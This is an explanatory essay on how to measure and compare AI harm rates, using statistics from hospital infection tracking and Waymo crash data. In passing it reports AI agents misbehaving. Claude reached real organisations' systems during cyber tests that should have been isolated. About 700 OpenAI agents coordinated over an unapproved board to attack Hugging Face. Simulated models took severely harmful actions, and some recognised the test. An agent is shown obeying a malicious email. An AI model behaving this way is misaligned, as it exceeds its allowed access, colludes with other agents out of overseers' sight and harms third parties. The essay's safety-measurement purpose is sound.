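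Measuring a rate takes much more exposure than showing that it is below a limit. For counts above about 30, the 95% margin of error as a share of the rate is roughly:

**relative margin ≈ 1.96 ÷ √(number of harms)**

Estimating a death rate to within 20% therefore requires 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that cars as safe as human drivers would have to travel 8.8 billion miles to produce that many, which would take the same fleet about 400 years. Safer cars would have to drive even farther. Injuries are easier to study because they are about 70 times as common as deaths. A few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate.

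For an AI agent, suppose a company wants to claim fewer than 1 harm per 100,000 tasks. The number of tasks it needs depends on how many harms occur along the way:

| Harms during the test | Tasks needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |
| 5 | 1.05 million |
| 10 | 1.70 million |

The company should choose the length of the test beforehand. If it keeps extending the test until the numbers look good enough, its chance of passing with an unsafe agent is higher than 5%.

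Agents can build up exposure much faster than cars. A product that handles 100,000 tasks a day would reach 300,000 in three days. But the table assumes that somebody notices every harm. If the reporting probability is lower, the limit for a record with no reported harms becomes:

**95% upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ (tasks × reporting probability)**

If users report 5% of harms, 300,000 tasks without a report only show that the rate is below about 20 per 100,000.

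The calculation also assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same, as Lorenzo Strigini points out in a comment on Kalra and Paddock (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). AI companies often replace their models within months. Strictly speaking, each replacement resets the count of harm-free tasks to zero, unless the company can show that the change did not affect safety.

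### Six runs in 141,006

After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own cyber security tests for similar accidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude gained access to real organisations' systems during exercises that should have been cut off from the internet. Four of the six runs involved the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

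| | Count | Per 100,000 runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected runs | 6 | 4.3 | 1.6 to 9.3 |
| Incidents | 3 | 2.1 | 0.4 to 6.2 |

The square-root formula is inaccurate with so few events, so the interval has to be calculated exactly, by finding the range of long-run averages that could plausibly produce a count of six. If the average were 2.2 affected runs per 141,006, a count of six or more would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 13.1, a count of six or fewer would be equally rare. Dividing 2.2 and 13.1 by 141,006 gives the interval in the table.

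These intervals cover only the effect of chance. They don't allow for the possibility that most of the runs were never at risk. Anthropic describes the 141,006 as runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, but does not say how many had the faulty open connection that led to the incidents. Like hospital stays too short to count towards an infection rate, runs without the fault dilute the result. The six affected runs would then give very different rates:

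| Runs with the faulty connection | Share of those runs affected |
|---|---|
| 141,006 | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 6% |

A later experiment suggests that the rate among runs at risk could be high. Anthropic simulated a similar exercise and counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action. The share was 82% for Mythos 5, 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic's figure of 150 runs is for each model, the margin of error is about 6 to 8 percentage points, which is too wide to separate the two newer models. The larger uncertainty is how realistic the exercise was, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and some models correctly believed they were in a simulation.

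The count of six runs was also too low. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its first search had missed some transcripts with internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to four incidents in seven runs. Dividing seven by 141,006 would probably be wrong, because the missed runs do not seem to have been part of the original set.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training sessions and many tests unrelated to cyber security, and found no other case as severe. Seven in 481 million is about 1.5 per 100 million, roughly 1/2,900 of the original rate of affected runs. The rate is lower only because the new denominator includes a huge number of sessions with little or no chance of such an accident.

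A count of zero accidents supports a low upper limit on the accident rate only if somebody has looked for accidents. Without the search, Anthropic might have counted none, since the two organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. By the rule of three, the upper limit would then have been 2.1 per 100,000 runs, half the rate that the review found.

### One accident or 700

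People at first believed that one or two agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) raised that number to about 700. Some 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages through an unapproved shared board.

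Of the 1,200 agents, 58% took part. If they had acted independently, the 95% interval for that share would be about 56% to 61%. But the data come from a single episode, so that interval is too narrow for an estimate of how often such agents attack outsiders. In another group of 1,200, anywhere from none to all of the agents might have joined an attack.

The agents influenced one another by sharing their findings on the message board, although OpenAI says its agents are meant to stay isolated from one another in most training and tests. They were also similar to begin with. According to CyberScoop, two models were involved, and one was mainly responsible. Copies of the same model will often make the same mistake in the same situation, even if they never communicate.

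The 700 counts the agents that took part, not the harms they caused. In a hospital, the numerator counts injuries to patients, not the staff involved. Counting victims gives a different total. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs and an account at another service. The same events can therefore count as one breach, at least three victims or about 700 agents. An insurer paying for the damage would count victims, while someone estimating how often such breaches happen should count one breach.

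An outbreak of infection on a hospital ward raises the same problem. Suppose a ward has 12 cases of a stomach infection in a year. If they came from 12 separate lapses in hygiene, the 95% interval for the yearly average is about 6 to 21 lapses. If one contaminated sink infected all 12 patients in the same week, there was only one lapse, and the interval is 0.03 to 5.6. The patients were equally ill either way, so the count of harms should include all 12. But after the outbreak, the hospital knows much less about how many infections to expect next year, when there could be none or another dozen.

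The same applies to a record without accidents. The rule of three requires independent events with a constant probability, as O’Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, points out. Suppose a company tests an agent in 3,000 runs and sees no harm, but the test consists of 10 set-ups repeated 300 times each. If a hidden flaw depends entirely on the set-up, all 300 runs will go wrong or none will. The company has then effectively made 10 observations, not 3,000. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for groups of similar observations:

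**effective runs = runs ÷ (1 + (runs per set-up − 1) × correlation)**

The correlation is 0 if runs with the same set-up are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always have the same outcome.

| Correlation | Effective runs | 95% upper limit on the share harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 752 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 97 | 3% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the limit four times as high. The company can't estimate the correlation from its own test, because every run had the same result. It would learn more from trying 3,000 different set-ups once each. Anthropic had a similar problem when it studied the Mythos 5 incident by repeatedly restarting the model from the same points. It notes that more samples from those points would have added little precision because their results were highly correlated.

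The four runs that hit the same organisation are also linked, because they were repeats of one exercise by one model, Opus 4.7. Counting them separately makes the interval narrower than the evidence justifies. Its upper end is about six times its lower end when counting runs, but 14 times when counting incidents.

Even the three incidents were not fully independent. These three and the fourth all happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a configuration mistake had left the internet connection open. If we count mistakes rather than incidents, there was only one. The rate per run is therefore a poor guide to what will happen once the mistake has been fixed, or to how often a company will make another one like it.

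### Exposure between accidents

When harm is rare, hospitals can also measure the time or exposure between harms. *Going commando as part of a multifaceted intervention to reduce CAUTIs* (Linam, Wannemacher and colleagues, 2025) describes urinary catheter infections in a 56-bed children's intensive care unit in the United States. Infections became more frequent from July 2019. In March 2021 staff stopped putting nappies on children with catheters, and that August they introduced a device that keeps urine from flowing back into the bladder. The last column below is 1,000 divided by the infection rate.

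| Period | Infections per 1,000 catheter-days | Average days between infections | Catheter-days between infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 to June 2019 | 0.5 | 349 | 2,000 |
| July 2019 to February 2021 | 3.3 | 88 | 300 |
| March 2021 to February 2024 | 0.9 | 200 | 1,100 |

The average gaps imply only about three infections in the first period, seven in the second and five or six in the third. A monthly rate would be zero in most months and jump in any month with an infection. In the last period the unit had roughly 170 catheter-days a month, so a single infection gave a monthly rate of about 6 per 1,000, nearly twice the average for the worst period.

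A gap between infections provides evidence even before it ends. The constant-hazard formula for hospital stays gives the chance that a gap lasts longer than a given time as e^(−time ÷ average gap). The chance of a gap longer than three times the average is therefore e^(−3), or 5%, which is another form of the rule of three. The longest gap after the changes was 573 days. If the average gap were still 88 days, as it was earlier, any given gap would have a 0.15% chance of lasting that long, and the chance that at least one of six gaps would do so is about 1%. Infections had therefore almost certainly become rarer than in the worst period.

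That does not show that removing nappies caused the improvement. The hospital started the project because of an unusually bad period, so some improvement was likely anyway. Linam and colleagues also acknowledge that extra training may have helped. The long gap also does not show that the unit had become safer than it was before 2019. At the original average of 349 days, about one gap in five would last at least 573 days.

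The number of days between infections can be a misleading measure of risk when catheter use changes. From the first period to the second, the average gap fell to about a quarter of its earlier length in days, but to less than a sixth in catheter-days. The figures imply that on a typical day about six children had a catheter in the first period and between three and four in the second. With fewer catheters in use, infections were further apart in time than they would otherwise have been, so the gap in days understated the increase in risk.

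The use of AI agents can change much faster, so a company should measure the gap between accidents in tasks instead of days. In the earlier example, where the number of tasks quadrupled and the harm rate halved, accidents happened twice as often per day, even though the agents did twice as many tasks between accidents.

Short gaps can also reveal linked accidents. If accidents are independent and the hazard is constant, the next one has about a 1% chance of happening within a hundredth of the average gap. If two accidents happen that close together, the company should look for a shared cause before treating them as separate evidence about the rate.

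Measuring the gaps between accidents requires finding every accident, though, and a late discovery can split one gap into two. In July 2026, Anthropic dated its earliest incidents to April. In August it found another that had happened in January, so any record of the gaps would have needed correcting back that far.

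## Comparing one rate with another

Comparing two harm rates can be unfair even when both are accurate. A hospital that treats mostly frail patients can have a higher infection rate than one that treats healthier people, even if its care is better. A hospital's mix of high-risk and low-risk patients is called its case mix, and the equivalent for an AI agent is its mix of high-risk and low-risk tasks.

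### The safer model with the higher rate

Suppose two companies sort their models' tasks into easy and hard ones and count the harms in each group:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| Harms per 1,000 easy tasks | 1 | **0.8** |
| Hard tasks | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Harms per 1,000 hard tasks | 20 | **16** |
| Total harms | 29 | 84 |
| Harms per 1,000 tasks overall | **2.9** | 8.4 |

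Model Y's harm rate is a fifth lower than model X's on both easy and hard tasks, but its overall rate is nearly three times as high because half of its tasks are hard, compared with a tenth of X's. A customer who chose X for its lower overall rate would suffer more harm on either kind of task.

Standardisation removes the effect of case mix by applying both models' rates to the same mix of tasks:

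**standardised rate = share of easy tasks × easy rate + share of hard tasks × hard rate**

With an equal mix, X has 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 10.5 harms per 1,000 tasks and Y has 8.4. The figure for X is hypothetical, since X has never done that mix of work.

The choice of mix affects the rates and sometimes the ranking. Y has a lower rate than X on any mix because it is safer on both kinds of task. But suppose a third model, Z, causes 2 harms per 1,000 easy tasks and 15 per 1,000 hard ones. Its rate is lower than X's on an equal mix (8.5 against 10.5) and higher on X's own mix (3.3 against 2.9). Companies should therefore publish a rate for each kind of task, so that customers can apply their own mix.

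Adding trivial tasks also lowers an overall rate. If X's users start asking it to set reminders, and it sets 90,000 without doing any harm, its overall rate falls from 2.9 to 0.29 per 1,000 tasks, though the same 29 people are harmed. As with splitting one action into five, this can happen without cheating, since people did ask for the reminders. The dilution shows up in separate rates only if reminders have their own category. If the company counts them as easy tasks, X's easy rate falls from 1 to about 0.09 per 1,000.

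Standardisation also corrects only for recorded differences. If Y's hard tasks are harder than X's in ways nobody recorded, the standardised rates understate how safe Y is compared with X.

### Observed and expected infections

US hospitals use a related method for infections. CDC, the public health agency that collects their figures, calculates a standardised infection ratio:

**ratio = infections observed ÷ infections expected**

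The expected number comes from a statistical model based on national data from an earlier year. The model estimates how many infections a hospital would have had if its infection rate had matched the national rate for its types of ward and other characteristics, such as its size. A ratio below 1 means the hospital had fewer infections than expected.

The type of ward matters a great deal. Patel and colleagues cite a rate of about 0.75 catheter infections per 1,000 catheter-days in adult inpatient units in 2020, while earlier research on adult intensive care found rates from 1.2 to 4.5. Suppose the national rates are 2 in intensive care and 0.75 elsewhere:

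| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Catheter-days in intensive care | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Catheter-days on other wards | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Infections observed | 6 | 6 |
| Infections expected | 9.5 | 5.75 |
| Ratio | 0.63 | 1.04 |

Both hospitals have one infection per 1,000 catheter-days, but A did better than expected and B slightly worse. Six infections at each hospital are too few to be sure of either result. The 95% interval for the ratio of observed to expected infections runs from about 0.2 to 1.4 for A and from 0.4 to 2.3 for B.

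This method works for small hospitals because it needs only the total number of infections and the exposure on each ward, not a reliable infection rate for each type of ward. But each ratio reflects the hospital's own case mix, so two hospitals' ratios are not strictly comparable. Suppose two agents each cause 2 harms per 1,000 easy tasks and 10 per 1,000 hard ones, and the industry averages are 1 and 10. An agent with 9,000 easy tasks and 1,000 hard ones causes 28 harms where 19 were expected, a ratio of 1.47. An agent with the opposite mix causes 92 where 91 were expected, a ratio of 1.01. The agents are equally dangerous, but the first has a higher ratio because it does more easy tasks, on which both are worse than average.

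For models X and Y, the ratio of observed to expected harms gives the right answer. If we take their combined record as the industry average, X has 29 harms against 25 expected (1.16) and Y has 84 against 88 (0.95).

To calculate such ratios for real agents, a body like the CDC would have to collect data on harms and exposure from many companies, using the same definitions and task categories. The companies would also have to search for harm equally thoroughly, or the one that searched least would get the best ratio. They should not decide for themselves which tasks are hard. If X's company relabelled 500 easy tasks as hard, its expected harms would rise from 25 to 33 and its ratio would fall from 1.16 to 0.88. Categories based on facts in the activity log, such as which tools the agent could use, would be harder to manipulate.

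The expected number should also exclude risks that the company controls. Agents with full access to a machine and no sandbox probably do more harm, but raising the expected number for them would excuse the company for leaving out the sandbox. The averages would also need to be updated often. If agents became much safer within a year, nearly every company would look good compared with the old averages.

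### Driverless cars and human drivers

Self-driving cars have the best-measured exposure of any widely used AI system, and human drivers are a natural comparison. Waymo reports on its regularly updated Safety Impact page that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas by June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
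|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Waymo shows its intervals as error bars, so the intervals in the table are recalculated from the crash counts implied by its percentages (183, 80 and 3). The recalculation treats the human rates as exact. This is reasonable for chance variation, because the human drivers covered billions of miles.

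The company's latest peer-reviewed version is Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which covers 56.7 million miles. It found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with a 95% interval of 87% to 99%. In the June 2026 figures, the reduction at intersections is still 96%, but the reduction in rear-end crashes is only 48%. Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

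The human benchmark comes from police records and official mileage estimates for the same areas. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. As another correction for case mix, it gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crash rates are usually higher in dense districts.

People often don't report their crashes to the police, while Waymo must report even minor ones to the federal regulator. For injury crashes, Waymo raises the human rate using a government estimate that 32% go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the other two human rates, so they are probably too low.

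The two rates must also count the same thing. When two human drivers collide, police record one crash, but two vehicles have crashed. In 2022, the United States had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. If a self-driving fleet's crashed vehicles per million miles were compared with 1.9 instead of 3.3, the fleet would look almost twice as dangerous as it is. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) has a similar mismatch. It compares 1.67 incidents per million self-driving miles with about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers, though it advises caution. The incidents include near misses and come from several places, while the miles are only those driven in California.

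### An independent check

A study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, accounted for unreported crashes by removing minor crashes from the companies' reports, rather than by adding missing human crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 records from 2021 to 2024. Removing duplicates and events that were not really crashes on public roads left 736 crashes. They read the description of each crash and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police.

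IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The injury figure is close to Waymo's own 82%, although the methods and periods differ.

The 68% figure may be affected by case mix. Collision Repair Mag reports 64 crashes in almost 50 million driverless miles and 900,509 in about 222 billion human miles, or about 1.28 and 4.06 crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate is 68% lower when calculated directly from these totals, so IIHS apparently did not adjust the figure for how Waymo's miles were divided among cities.

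IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 76% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin. Weighting these results by Waymo's 2024 mileage gives a reduction of about 60%, though this assumes that human drivers crash equally often in every city. The Austin result is unreliable because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, and human drivers would average about two crashes over that distance.

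In San Francisco, Waymo claims a 90% reduction in injury crashes, far more than the 35% reduction that Teoh and colleagues at IIHS found for all reportable crashes. The two figures cover different outcomes and years, but the difference in benchmarks probably matters too. IIHS used the whole urban area, while Waymo adjusts for the streets its cars use. If those streets are riskier than average, the IIHS figure understates the benefit.

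IIHS could study only Waymo because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. Regulators therefore cannot compare crashes per mile across self-driving companies at national level, although Santoro writes that they can. The IIHS data include 50 reportable crashes by Cruise and 10 by Zoox, two other operators, but nobody can tell from those numbers which company's cars were safer. In June 2025 the regulator also raised the threshold for reporting minor crashes, so a later fall in reports would not prove that driving had improved.

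### Objections to the Waymo figures

Driverless cars often travel empty, with nobody inside to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an unoccupied car. Among the crashes Jang compared, somebody was hurt in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of those with human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises the 28% to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

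Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The airbag argument is stronger, because crashes in which airbags deploy are also down 82%. Empty cars could still explain part of the fall in injuries. If injuries rose in proportion to Jang's figures (from 28% to 44%), Waymo's rate would be about 1.0 per million miles, still 72% below the human benchmark. This is only a rough check, since trips with passengers may differ from empty ones in route and timing.

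Another objection is that the human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo says it aims to compare its cars with driving as it is now, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. A study of insurance claims that the reinsurer Swiss Re conducted with Waymo partly addresses the objection about old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars.

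The results also apply only where the cars have driven, which is on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Matching the benchmark to those roads makes the comparison fairer but does not show how the cars would do in snow or on freeways. Waymo also does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

Waymo's totals combine many versions of its software. Between Waymo's data updates for March and June 2026, its cars drove another 51 million miles and had about 27 injury crashes, or 0.5 per million miles, compared with 0.7 before. The newer software may be safer, but a difference of that size could also be due to chance.

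It is still uncertain how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. The 271 million miles are close to that, but the calculation applies only if nobody dies over the full distance. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful result on deaths, and it does not publish a separate rate for them.

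### What people doing the same work would have done

If a driverless taxi replaces an Uber, the relevant baseline is the Uber driver's crash rate on the same streets, which may differ from the average driver's. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) attempted this comparison for San Francisco and found that supervised test cars crashed about as often as human drivers. At that time Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles there. The paper's rates ranged from 14 to 64 crashes per million miles, far above the police-reported figures, presumably because they included very minor contact. Waymo says that public data on taxis and ride-hailing are still too limited for a comparison across many outcomes.

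AI agents' accident rates need a human baseline. People also delete the wrong folder and send emails to the wrong person, but few employers record how often. Rates per task are the most useful for this comparison because people and agents can do the same tasks, while a tool call has no human equivalent. Harms caused by people and by agents must also be equally likely to be found. If a company searches its agent's logs but relies on its staff to report their own mistakes, the agent will look worse than it is compared with the staff.

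A baseline is also needed to separate harm that AI causes from harm that merely occurs during its use. In the earlier example, 10 of every 1,000 patients were harmed in hospital stays involving AI. If 9 per 1,000 were harmed in similar stays without AI, the AI would account for about 1 per 1,000. If 12 were harmed without it, the AI may have prevented harm. These are net figures, so an AI system that caused five injuries and prevented four would seem to have caused one.

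Patients who get AI-assisted care may be sicker to begin with, so Santoro calls for a controlled comparison. An employer could run one by randomly assigning similar tasks to agents and staff. Suppose each group does 10,000 tasks, and the agents cause 50 harms and the staff 40. The best estimate is that the agents add one harm per 1,000 tasks, but a difference of ten harms could easily arise by chance.

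Sometimes nobody would have done the work without the agent. All the harm is then additional, and so are the benefits.

### From tests to ordinary use

Safety tests often put an agent in situations designed to make it fail. The result is a rate of harm in those situations, not in everyday work. To estimate the everyday rate, one also needs to know how often such situations arise:

**harms per session = chance that the situation arises × chance of harm when it does**

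Suppose an agent obeys a malicious email in 30% of tests, and its customers run 10 million sessions a year. The number of harmful sessions depends mostly on what share of sessions contain such an email, which few companies know. If the share is one in 10,000, the estimate is 300 harmful sessions a year, and if it is one in 100, the estimate is 30,000. Multiplying 30% by all 10 million sessions gives 3 million, which would be right only if every session contained a malicious email.

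Even the 30% may not hold outside the test. It would be too low for real attackers, who can change their emails until one works. If the testers chose the most effective of many attacks, it may be too high. The agent may also behave differently if it recognises the test. The same problems apply to Anthropic's simulation, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs.

Tests are still useful for comparing two models in the same situations and for finding faults before customers do. A company can make them more informative by estimating how often each situation occurs, for example by searching a random sample of real sessions for malicious emails.

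Rates from real use do not always transfer either. In the June figures, Waymo's cars had 0.56 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 0.86 in Los Angeles. The Phoenix rate would have underpredicted injury crashes in Los Angeles by about a third. Waymo's advantage over human drivers also varied, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

### Trivial and fatal harms

An overall harm rate counts a bruise the same as a death. Griffin and Resar therefore sort adverse events into five categories, lettered E to I. The letters come from an index of medication errors in which A to D cover events without harm. The right-hand column lists possible equivalents for agents.

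| Category | Harm to a patient | Possible equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| E | Temporary, and required intervention | Deleted files that the user restores from a backup |
| F | Temporary, and caused or prolonged a hospital stay | A business that cannot trade for several days |
| G | Permanent | Data that nobody can recover |
| H | Required intervention to sustain life | An emergency repair that keeps a vital service running |
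| I | Death | Death |

Suppose Agent P causes 100 harms per million tasks, 99 in category E and one in G. Agent Q causes 50, with 30 in E and 20 in G. Q has half the overall rate but causes 20 times as many permanent harms. A company could weight each category and add them up, but someone would have to decide how many restored folders are as bad as one lost archive. An insurer can base the weights on the cost of claims, but setting them is much harder when some of the harms are deaths.

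The categories also have to allow for different kinds of harm. The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* rates AI incidents from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and distinguishes ten types of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and violations of human rights. A severe financial loss and a severe injury may get the same score without being equally bad.

Waymo's method of reporting severity would also suit agents. Its most serious category is "serious injury or worse", which includes deaths. If that category excluded deaths, a change that turned some serious injuries into deaths would look like an improvement. An AI company could publish one rate for all harms, one for permanent harm or worse, and one for deaths.

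The rates for severe harm will be less precise because they are based on fewer events. Combining events of all severities would produce a larger count, but most of those events would be minor. For example, in 41% of the collisions that Waymo reported to the regulator, every vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile per hour.

### When the total matters more than the rate

A falling harm rate does not mean that less harm occurs. If people use an agent ten times as much while its harm rate halves, total harm grows fivefold:

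**10 × 0.5 = 5**

Each task is safer than before, but five times as many people need help, so whoever provides that help needs to know the total number. A hospital planning its intensive care beds, for instance, has to know how many injured patients will arrive.

Waymo's driverless cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. If they replaced all human driving at that rate, they could cover 5.6 times as many miles, an increase of about 460%, before injury crashes returned to their old level. Waymo understates its own case by saying its service would have to increase overall driving by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes. It mistakenly bases that figure on its cars having over 80% fewer crashes.

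In September 2026, Waymo also turned its rate into a total, stating that at least 841 people had avoided injury. The calculation assumes that people would otherwise have driven every mile that Waymo's cars drove. If a quarter of those miles replaced bus rides or walks, or came from trips that nobody would otherwise have made, the number of injury crashes avoided would be about 585.

For catastrophes, the count is more important than the rate. An agent that shuts down a country's power grid once in ten billion tasks has a tiny harm rate, but the billions of harmless tasks don't make the blackout any less damaging. A government would want to investigate the first such disaster, and preferably the near misses before it, rather than wait for enough disasters to estimate the rate precisely.

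Hospitals treat some much smaller accidents in a similar way. NHS England's *Patient safety data* defines "never events", such as surgery on the wrong part of the body, as "wholly preventable" because strong national safeguards exist against them. NHS England publishes monthly counts of these events, rather than rates, by type and hospital organisation. Since the safeguards should have prevented every case, even one is a reason to find out what went wrong.

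An AI company could keep a similar list, but only for accidents that an existing safeguard ought to prevent. The list would include an agent escaping from a sandbox, but probably not an agent deleting the wrong file after a user has given it full access to the machine, because nothing was in place to stop it.
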